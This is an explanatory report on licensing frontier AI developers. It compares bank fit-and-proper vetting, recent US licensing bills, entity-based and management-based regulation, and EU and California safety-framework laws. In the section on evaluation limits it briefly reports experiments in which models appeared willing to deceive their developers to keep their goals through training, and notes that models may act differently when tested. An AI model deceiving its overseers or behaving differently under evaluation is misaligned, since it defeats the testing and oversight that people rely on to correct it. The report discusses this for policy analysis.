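# Fit-and-Proper Tests and Corporate Governance Requirements for Licensed AI Developers

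## What a fit-and-proper test is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's judgment on whether the people who run or own a firm are honest, competent and suitable for the role. Regulators usually apply it as part of licensing. A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, and a licensee is a company that holds or has applied for one. The applicant has to satisfy the regulator before it starts work, whereas under ordinary liability law somebody has to show afterwards that the company did harm. Once the firm is licensed, officials supervise it for as long as it stays in the business, inspecting it, rating it and demanding corrections.

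Banks and insurers have worked under such arrangements for decades. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and, at one point, OpenAI have proposed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these proposals concern the models, but a few also cover the company's board and management, the people a fit-and-proper test assesses.

### The bank charter as an example

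A group that wants to open a national bank in the United States applies to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for a charter. The founders submit a business plan, financial forecasts and the sources of the bank's capital. The proposed directors, senior executives and large shareholders also submit personal histories and details of their finances, and officials run background checks on them. Besides checking for a clean record, officials consider whether the chief executive has run anything comparable, whether the directors together know enough to challenge the chief executive, and whether a dominant shareholder might use the bank to fund other ventures.

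A new bank normally receives preliminary approval with conditions attached, then the charter itself once it has raised its capital and put its staff and systems in place. Examiners then return every 12 to 18 months, with access to the bank's books and staff. An investor who later wants to take control of the bank also needs clearance. British and European regulators call this kind of vetting a "fit and proper" test, and American bank law requires much the same vetting under other names.

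Supervisors assess people's character and competence partly because the results of decisions arrive late. A reckless loan, for example, can look sound for years. These assessments have never replaced minimum capital requirements, which supervisors also set and check against the accounts.

### Why some want more than model tests

AI's closest equivalent to such numbers is the model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. A licence could rest on evaluations alone, and a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, comes close to that. Under the text on congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. But evaluations can miss abilities.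 *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) reported that even leading developers were finding new capabilities and safety problems after release. It described the science of evaluation as very much in its infancy in January 2024, though methods have advanced since. Models may also behave differently under test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites early experiments in which models seemed ready to deceive their developers to keep their original goals through training, but notes that researchers dispute how well those experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Results can also come too late, because dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a thief could copy a model from a badly secured computing cluster before anyone had finished testing it.

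These are reasons to want something in addition to evaluations. They do not show that a judgment about management would be any more accurate.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. It was an unusual request from a company that would have been among the first licensees, and critics read it as an attempt to keep out competitors. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that included licensing for advanced models.

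Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, then outlined what such a regime might contain. The analysis opens with a failure of corporate governance at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and five of the six board members lost their seats. Smith took the episode as evidence that self-regulation has limits. The proposed remedy, however, is based on the technical stages of AI development. Assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it could each require a separate licence. Microsoft might need one for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI might need one to train a model and another to release it. The conditions would cover information security, evaluations and monitoring after release. Programmes against insider threats are about the closest they come to addressing the quality of the organisation, and none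 covers who should sit on the board.

The most far-reaching bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It is mainly a ban, but it also contains a permit system. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its full staff and published clear rules. From then on, companies could develop or sell advanced systems only if they held a charter that the department had granted.

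Some of the powers behind that charter resemble those of a bank supervisor. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and that the secretary could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The bill could also bar individuals from the industry for ten years. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), adds a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or evade the prohibitions and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals. That summary dates from the bill's announcement and is broader in one respect than the version Stan describes. It covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, while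 the later text refers to systems that exceed human performance in most tasks. What an applicant would have to prove to get a charter would depend heavily on rules that have not been written, because the department that would write them does not exist yet.

A week later, on October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal published a proposal that openly borrows from banking. The announcement from her office, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), describes a charter that combines the constant oversight and structural separation of national banking with the kind of testing governments require for nuclear materials. The details are in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one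 would need a charter from a new federal authority. Every board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it. Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications each quarter under penalty of perjury. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

Jayapal's framework comes closest of these proposals to a test of the company, but it still falls well short. It prescribes which kinds of people sit on a board, whereas a fit-and-proper test would assess whether a particular safety specialist or chief executive is suitable for the job, and could reject one who was not. High-risk systems would also need separate federal approval after tests in government facilities, so the charter would be required in addition to evaluations. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does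 not define "AI company".

### The case for regulating the company

The fullest argument for regulating the company itself is in a paper by Dean Ball, who co-wrote it before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale. They call this entity-based regulation and contrast it with rules for particular models and rules for particular uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with how a law decides whom it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a later amendment added a cost of at least $100 million). That same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.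 Such models also improve when given more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Even training compute is hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a model that needs less compute because a covered model helped to invent a more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but in many different ways, and that companies would have reason to keep their models just under whatever threshold lawmakers chose.

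A law could instead name the dangerous properties directly and apply to any model that shows them. One objection is that a developer regulated only when it finds something dangerous has a reason not to look. The public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks, so this incentive could leave it less informed.

They consider rules about use no better. A user can do little about a model that learned to deceive during training. Such rules also spread the burden widely. For example, under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment because it advertised a job on social media.

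For a fitness test, the more important claim is that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet new staff, one of whom then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such things. Two models can also be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns both a highly capable autonomous agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model trained on that subject. A review of either model alone could miss the problem.

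Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their comparison from finance. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug development, by contrast, is slow, regulators approve each drug, and the manufacturer can seldom make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A widely used AI system seems closer to the bank account than to the pill, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on defences against new attacks. The comparison is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss. After that, even a well-run company has little more control over its product than a drug maker has.

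Their sample wording for the trigger would define a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they say lawmakers could change it or count only spending on computing. (Jayapal's framework also uses a $1 billion threshold, but it applies to the company's value, and firms below it need charters too.) Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily.

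A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Corporate law lets judges disregard a sham company and hold its owners responsible, and banking regulation treats firms under common control as one. They expect such evasion to be easy to spot because they estimate that there are only five to ten American frontier firms. That seems right for crude evasion, though perhaps less so for joint ventures and cloud partnerships that have a real commercial purpose.

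Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. They concede that regulating the largest firms would not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They maintain that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own, and they suggest heavy public investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They say they have no very good answer on how to regulate everyone else.

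They also describe a range of possible duties for covered companies without endorsing any particular one. The lightest would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities it finds. Stricter duties would require it to adopt procedures for managing risk, then perhaps to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board or bring in independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training for operators. They do call some form of meaningful transparency prudent.

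The paper gives a regulator good reason to look at how a company guards its secrets, screens its staff and handles its models internally, all of which are the work of management. But it is not an argument for a fit-and-proper test, because it leaves open whether officials could tell good management from bad in an AI company.

### Who opposes licensing

President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

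Libertarian critics object to the bill's breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill forbids any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models automate research, so by their account the ban would cover products already in use. The magazine also objects that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection to the traits is strong against this bill but weaker against a licence based on management, which would need no such list, although "suitable for the role" is also an imprecise standard.

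Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same 2023 hearing as Altman, still wants an agency and is open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he rejects the bill because the ban would be permanent and because the United States would impose it alone.

Smith favours licensing but warns that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies, and that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups. It would not help a company about to cross the threshold, which would need approval from an authority whose staff know only its established rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list as unresolved the danger that regulation might make authoritarian capture easier. That danger seems greater with a fitness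 test than with most other rules, because the test gives officials a say in who may run an AI company.

### The position in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to apply a true fit-and-proper test to AI developers. In the United States, the Sanders–Casar bill has not passed and Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill. Some states require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York has a disclosure law that covers ownership, but neither kind of law lets an official refuse permission because a director is dishonest or incompetent. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report incidents, but does not vet the people in charge. China requires providers of public chatbots to register and pass a security assessment of the service and its output. A US federal discussion draft of June 2026 would license auditors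 rather than developers. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verification body to check that they follow their own safety frameworks and that those frameworks are adequate.

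## Choosing what the licence rests on: test results, prescribed safeguards or management

Before a licensing authority can ask who runs a company, it has to decide what the company must prove to get a licence. It might demand a particular result from tests of the model, as Senator Hawley's bill would. It might prescribe safeguards, such as a way of storing the model's weights. Or it might require the company to study its own risks, choose its own controls and show that it keeps to them. Legal scholars call this last option management-based regulation. American food and chemical regulators have relied on it since the 1990s, so there is some record of how well it works.

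### Three ways to write a safety rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, then acts, then produces outputs, some of which harm other people. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage, for example by requiring a factory to install a particular filter. A performance-based rule applies to outputs, for example by limiting the factory's emissions but letting it choose how to meet the limit. A management-based rule applies to planning, and requires the factory to work out what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. Most such rules also require it to follow those procedures and keep records.

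Their main example is meat safety. Federal inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the hazards at every stage. It then marks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point, and decides how often to check the limit and what to do when a check fails. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can later find that the plan falls short of the regulation.

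Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when firms differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single technical rule suits them all, and when officials cannot easily measure the output they care about. If firms were alike and their technology stable, the government could identify a good safeguard once and require it everywhere. It could instead set a limit and leave the method to the firm if the output were easy to measure. Where neither is possible, the firm knows far more than the regulator about its own hazards, and a planning rule is meant to put that knowledge to use.

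### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has since applied the idea to AI with Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they compare a fixed rule to a roadside guardrail, which is useful only if somebody knows where the road goes. They prefer a leash, which allows some movement but needs a person to hold it.

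They argue mainly from the variety of AI systems, which recommend films, screen for cancer and steer cars, and which differ in their design, training data and ways of failing. Researchers at MIT have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from AI. Fixed rules can also backfire. A ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode, and it could prevent the developer from checking whether the model does so.

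Much of that variety disappears once a licence covers only frontier developers. The five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind all train large general-purpose models, whereas the federal rule on chemical accidents at work covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants. The case for flexibility in frontier AI therefore rests mainly on the speed of change. Coglianese and Lazer treat an industry as uniform only if its technology is fairly stable as well, and AI technology is not. For example, a technical rule written in 2023 would have missed reasoning models such as o1.

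An authority could reasonably prescribe minimum safeguards for parts of a developer's work that change more slowly, such as deciding which employees can copy a model's weights. Coglianese and Crum accept such rules as additions to a duty to manage risk, but not as replacements for it. They suggest, for example, that a rule might require a chatbot to offer crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

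Measurement is harder because, according to Coglianese and Crum, the outputs of concern can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They distinguish general-purpose models from narrow products. The test for ordinary car brakes also works for AI-assisted ones, but no standard test covers everything people do with a chatbot.

But regulators can sometimes measure a closely correlated proxy instead of the harm itself, according to Coglianese and Lazer. For instance, officials can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs instead of measuring them at the chimney. The usefulness of AI evaluations as proxies therefore depends largely on how closely their results track the eventual harm, and they probably do so better for some dangers than for others. A test of whether a model can find unknown flaws in software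 measures something close to the danger. A test of whether it will deceive its supervisors is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Neither test would reveal that an employee had stolen the model's weights.

So the conditions partly hold for frontier AI. They hold best for risks that arise inside the company, the same risks that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to favour regulating the company as a whole.

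### What planning rules have achieved

The broadest study concerns pollution. During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to control toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law is typical in how little it requires. A plant has to trace the chemicals it uses, look for ways to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the result, but it does not have to carry out the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases, measured in total pounds, fell further at plants subject to such laws than at other plants. The regulated plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source.

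The comparison with other plants matters because pollution was falling in many places anyway. Massachusetts credits its law with at least part of a 41% drop in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% drop in releases. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states did better than the national average without a comparable programme. Bennear's study is better evidence that the laws had some effect, though total pounds released is a crude measure that counts mild and deadly chemicals equally.

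Food safety offers a more direct measure of harm. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to study a planning requirement for juice producers. Its difference-in-differences design compared the change in the group affected by the rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Minor and Parrett estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

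The evidence on meat is more dramatic but weaker. The Department of Agriculture sampled products before and after HACCP and found that salmonella had become 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product. Across all foods, the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures only compare before and after, and the department had introduced limits on salmonella alongside the planning rule, so the limits may explain some of the decline. The figures for chemical plants have a similar flaw. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal worker-safety rule dates only from 1992.

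Overall, the record suggests that compulsory planning can reduce harm, but the evidence comes from harms common enough to count. A state can add up pounds of solvent every year and learn whether its law is working. An authority that licensed AI developers to prevent a rare catastrophe might see none for a decade and still not know whether the licences had helped.

### The problem of paper plans

The usual objection to management-based regulation is that firms will produce documents to satisfy the inspector and carry on as before. Coglianese and Lazer model this possibility.

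In their model a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of *Cp*. Once it has a plan, it decides whether to carry it out, which is worth *M* to the firm. *M* includes both costs and benefits, so it can be negative, and at the outset the firm knows only its expected value, *E(M)*. Without any penalties, the firm plans if *E(M)* is greater than *Cp* and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. That produces four cases:

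| Does the firm gain by planning? | Does it gain by carrying out the plan? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: *E(M)* > *Cp* | Yes: *M* > 0 | Nothing |
| No: *E(M)* < *Cp* | Yes: *M* > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: *E(M)* > *Cp* | No: *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No: *E(M)* < *Cp* | No: *M* < 0 | Both |

The Massachusetts law rests on the assumption that firms will gain from the changes they discover and only need a push to look for them. That seems to be right fairly often, since about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row of the table is probably the most common. In that case the government needs two penalties, one for failing to plan and another for failing to follow through. Each has to outweigh what the firm would save by the violation,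 even after allowing for the chance that nobody notices it.

Enforcing plans can discourage firms from commissioning useful studies, as they show with an example. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. Its expected value is $100,000, and the firm will commission it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes a loss of $100,000 before paying for the study, so the firm is better off not commissioning it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised the same problem with laws that apply only to developers who find something dangerous. A firm that is required to plan can instead leave out hazards that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to spot.

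Field evidence supports some of this. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44 of them, and 42 of those 44 had incomplete hazard analyses. Three years after a similar rule took effect for seafood, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

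These figures show that a regulator can require a risk analysis from every firm in an industry and receive many poor ones. They do not show how many firms were being cynical, because a small plant might leave out a hazard if nobody there knew enough microbiology. Nor do they show that the plans were useless, since salmonella was becoming less common over roughly the same period.

### Whether inspectors can judge a plan

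Coglianese and Lazer reply that planning rules work only if officials can tell a good plan from a bad one, and that American food regulators had not developed that ability. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors constantly present in every meat plant. They could see whether workers were following the plan, but most lacked the training to judge the plan itself. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the firm's own paperwork.

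An AI authority would have perhaps ten companies to examine instead of thousands of plants, so it could read every plan closely and approve each one before it took effect. Canada did this for fish processors while the United States did not, apparently because the Canadian regulator had more resources. Coglianese and Lazer recommend that regulators get involved early when it is hard to say in advance what an acceptable plan looks like and when firms have reason to hide what they find. Both seem true of frontier AI. But if a developer revises its safeguards every few months and officials need a year to review them, the authority will either delay improvements or approve documents that are already out of date.

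The regulator would also have to decide how much detail to demand. Massachusetts asked only for a good-faith and reasonable effort to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency listed eight subjects that a firm's operating instructions had to cover for each chemical process, including emergency shutdown and start-up after a shutdown or a major change. Vague requirements are hard to enforce fairly and let a friendly inspector overlook weaknesses, while detailed ones gradually turn into the prescriptive rules that the regulator wanted to avoid. Some agencies compromise by keeping the binding rule general and publishing detailed guidance that firms may depart from if they can justify it.

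Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, and the federal discussion draft on licensed auditors proposes using them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the government has to supervise the auditors too.

For AI, Coglianese and Crum would have a company record what each system is for, how it could fail and whom it could hurt. Staff would repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking the results and correcting the plan. The law could also require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Officials or auditors could inspect the documents and the underlying training information. The paper's example is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her consistently. Coglianese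 and Crum conjecture, plausibly, that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

They would impose stricter duties on developers with a bad record, up to official approval of the management plan and periodic reviews of how it operates, which comes close to a licence. They also separate three possible sources of trouble: a company may have harmful aims, it may have good aims but fail to build them into its system, or the system may not obey either the company or the regulator. A planning rule best suits the second problem. If the company's aims are harmful, a thorough plan may only help it to pursue them, so the regulator has to look at the people in charge. This is the best argument for adding a fit-and-proper test to a management-based licence. But Coglianese and Lazer caution in closing that officials who cannot specify the right technology or measure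 the right result will often struggle to say what good management is, and this applies to a fit-and-proper test as well.

### Safety frameworks under current law

Several governments already use a form of management-based regulation for frontier AI. They require or encourage developers to write a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Unlike under a licensing regime, developers do not need approval to start work. Officials' powers to act on a weak framework vary by jurisdiction.

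California went first among the US states. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a working group he had asked for advice recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It proposed that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check what they publish, that whistleblowers be protected, and that there be a system for reporting incidents. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed later in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains that developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. One of the law's aims is to produce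 better evidence for later laws.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and enforces its procedures internally. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish a compliant framework or departs from the one it has published. No official approves the framework first. A framework that omitted a required subject would break the law, but one that covered every subject with weak commitments might not, so in practice the state can more easily penalise a developer for breaking its commitments than for making inadequate ones.

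That gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little. The more specific its framework, the easier it is for the attorney general to prove a departure. A company that spends billions of dollars on research could lose far more than $1 million by delaying a model, so the fine alone would not make it keep an expensive promise, although bad publicity might. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision will largely determine whether anyone can hold a developer to its framework.

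Ziosi and colleagues trace similar laws in New York and Illinois to California's example. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on penalties after the fact and has no step at which the state approves a developer's framework. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, so its value will also depend on how readily the state can challenge a plan that is complete but poor.

The European Union gives officials more room to object. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories to the chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework and submit it to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to make named parts of the organisation responsible for managing risk, to give those parts adequate resources and to promote a healthy risk culture, such as by letting staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. These commitments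 go further into how a company is run than anything in SB 53.

A developer can put a model on sale without the AI Office approving its framework. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can investigate whether they have done so. It can then request further safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could therefore follow its own framework fully and still breach the Act because its measures were inadequate. Of these laws, the European one comes closest to letting an authority reject a framework on its merits, although the authority would be finding the company in breach of the Act, not refusing it a licence. The authority would probably also rely on evaluation results as evidence.

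### What a gate based on tests would do better

A licence that depended on test results would avoid many of these difficulties. Officials could set a pass mark and apply it equally to famous and unknown companies, without having to judge whether an executive's plan was sincere. Coglianese and Lazer accept that when the government can measure the output well, a performance standard generally costs less than prescribing technology, and it leaves firms free to find better methods.

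Meat inspection suggests why regulators are reluctant to rely on testing alone. Perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so a clean sample does not prove that the rest is clean. AI evaluations can likewise miss problems or finish too late, and a pass would not show how the company will behave when it discovers a problem six months later.

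The Department of Agriculture used both methods, keeping its salmonella tests as a check on the plans. An AI authority could likewise license a company on its management and treat a bad evaluation result as a reason to look again at how the company is run. Without evaluation results, it would lose that independent check and depend much more heavily on its judgment of the company's directors, controls and culture.

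## Vetting directors and senior executives

A management-based licence still depends on the people in charge, and bank regulators vet them individually. The European Central Bank has vetted directors of the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, and its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) explains how. Britain applies similar criteria and also makes banks name the executive responsible for each part of the business.

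### The European Central Bank's five criteria

A bank that wants to appoint a director must assess the candidate before the authorities do. It sends the authorities a questionnaire, a CV and its own statement that the person is suitable. Candidates sign an ECB (2021) declaration that they understand they may lose their approval if their answers are false or incomplete. The ECB normally interviews anyone about to become chief executive or chair of a major bank, and it can interview other candidates if it has concerns. It judges candidates on experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and the suitability of the board as a whole. These criteria come from the EU's banking directive, but each country writes them into its own law, so the details vary.

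To judge experience, officials look at how long the candidate held each job, how many people they managed and how recent the work was. The ECB presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, a significant part of them in senior management. Other executive directors need five years in senior posts. A non-executive chair needs ten years of relevant work and a non-executive director three, which can include academic posts. A candidate who falls short can still pass if the bank gives a good reason. For example, the bank might show that the candidate has knowledge it lacks, such as information technology, and promise training in basic banking. It can also argue that other directors make up for the gap.

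The ECB assumes that a candidate has a good reputation and looks for objective evidence against it. It asks for criminal records and for details of any investigation, regulatory penalty, insolvency, refused licence or dismissal from a position of trust. If there has been trouble, the candidate has to explain what they did to prevent it, and the bank's board has to say why it still has confidence in them. The standard is the same for small and large banks. The ECB generally disregards a decision more than five years old if it did not involve prison and nothing else about the candidate raises doubts.

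Many candidates are still under investigation or in court when they apply. The presumption of innocence holds in criminal cases, but the European Central Bank treats a prosecution as relevant. It gives a case more weight as it moves towards judgment, because the evidence becomes more reliable. It also gives more weight to allegations closely related to the duties the candidate would take on. It can rely on facts that another authority has firmly established, even while an appeal is pending. A candidate approved while a case is open must report any developments in it.

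Candidates for the top posts may also have to answer for failings at a previous employer. If a regulator made severe findings about a bank while the candidate sat on its board, the ECB asks what the candidate knew and whether he or she challenged colleagues, even if somebody else ran the department at fault.

Candidates disclose their personal and business ties to the bank, its main shareholders, clients, suppliers and competitors so that conflicts of interest can be identified. They also disclose lawsuits against the bank, recent political posts and debts to the bank above €200,000, apart from private mortgages. The ECB in principle treats a shareholding of more than 1% as material, and it counts the interests of close relatives too. A conflict disqualifies a candidate only if it poses a material risk that nobody can adequately manage. Ways to manage a conflict include selling the shares,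 resigning from another post or staying out of certain decisions.

A director with no conflicts of interest may still lack independence of mind and agree with everything the chief executive proposes. The ECB wants people with the courage to challenge colleagues and resist groupthink, but concedes that these qualities show mainly after a person has started the job.

A candidate's time commitment is easier to check. Candidates list all their posts, the days each one takes and the number of meetings. Officials become suspicious if a chair plans to spend less time on the bank than ordinary directors, or if the figures differ from those in an earlier application. At banks that count as significant under the directive, a director may hold at most one executive post with two non-executive posts, or four non-executive posts. Posts within one corporate group count as one, and charity posts do not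 count towards the limit, although the hours spent on them still matter. A candidate over the limit can give up a post or ask to keep one extra non-executive post, which the ECB allows only exceptionally.

Finally, the bank submits a list of all its directors and their skills, and says which gaps the new person would fill. Together, the directors should understand the bank's business, risks, accounts, technology and legal duties, with enough knowledgeable people in each area to debate it properly. If the only director who understands a specialised business retires, the bank can appoint a successor with the same knowledge.

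The ECB can approve a candidate subject to a condition, such as training or leaving another board, if the shortcoming is easy to fix. When the person is already in post, it prefers a deadline of no more than six months for meeting the condition. If the shortcoming is not easy to fix, the ECB refuses the candidate, after giving the bank and, where relevant, the candidate at least two weeks to respond.

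Approval lasts only as long as the person remains suitable. Banks must report relevant new facts without undue delay, and officials may find others during inspections. A press report or a whistleblower's complaint is not enough by itself to start a reassessment, but a final court ruling or a settlement should lead to one. Other possible triggers include misleading the authority, ignoring its important recommendations, repeatedly missing board meetings and acquiring a serious new conflict of interest. The ECB first considers how serious the facts are and whom they implicate. If they are serious enough, it takes a new decision, which can remove the director even if he or she has broken no banking rule. The evidence threshold would be awkward for an AI authority, since much of what outsiders know about the management of AI companies comes from journalists and former employees.

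The EU is now widening these checks under a 2024 revision of the banking directive. Officials will have to assess the chief financial officers and heads of control functions of large institutions as well as their directors, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026). In countries where officials assess people after their appointment, the revision also provides for applications before it. The EBA and the EU's securities regulator consulted until May 25, 2026 on new guidelines and standard contents for the questionnaire, the CV and the bank's own assessment.

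### Flowers, Staley and the British regime

Britain tightened its vetting after the financial crisis. Under the old system, the Financial Services Authority approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010, an appointment that later embarrassed it. Flowers had risen through the elected committees of the co-operative movement and had worked only briefly in a bank, as a young man. The regulator interviewed him, knew he had little banking experience and relied on deputy chairs with financial experience to compensate. In 2013 the bank disclosed a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Flowers that November how large the bank's assets were, he said £3 billion, when the correct figure was about £47 billion.

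A better chair might not have saved the bank, because many of its losses came from property loans acquired in a merger before Flowers took over. But he could hardly have challenged executives about a balance sheet he did not know. The case shows the risk of letting colleagues' knowledge make up for a candidate's ignorance, which the ECB's method still permits. The 2018 ban on Flowers working in finance concerned his personal conduct as chair, including his use of a work phone and email account, not his lack of knowledge.

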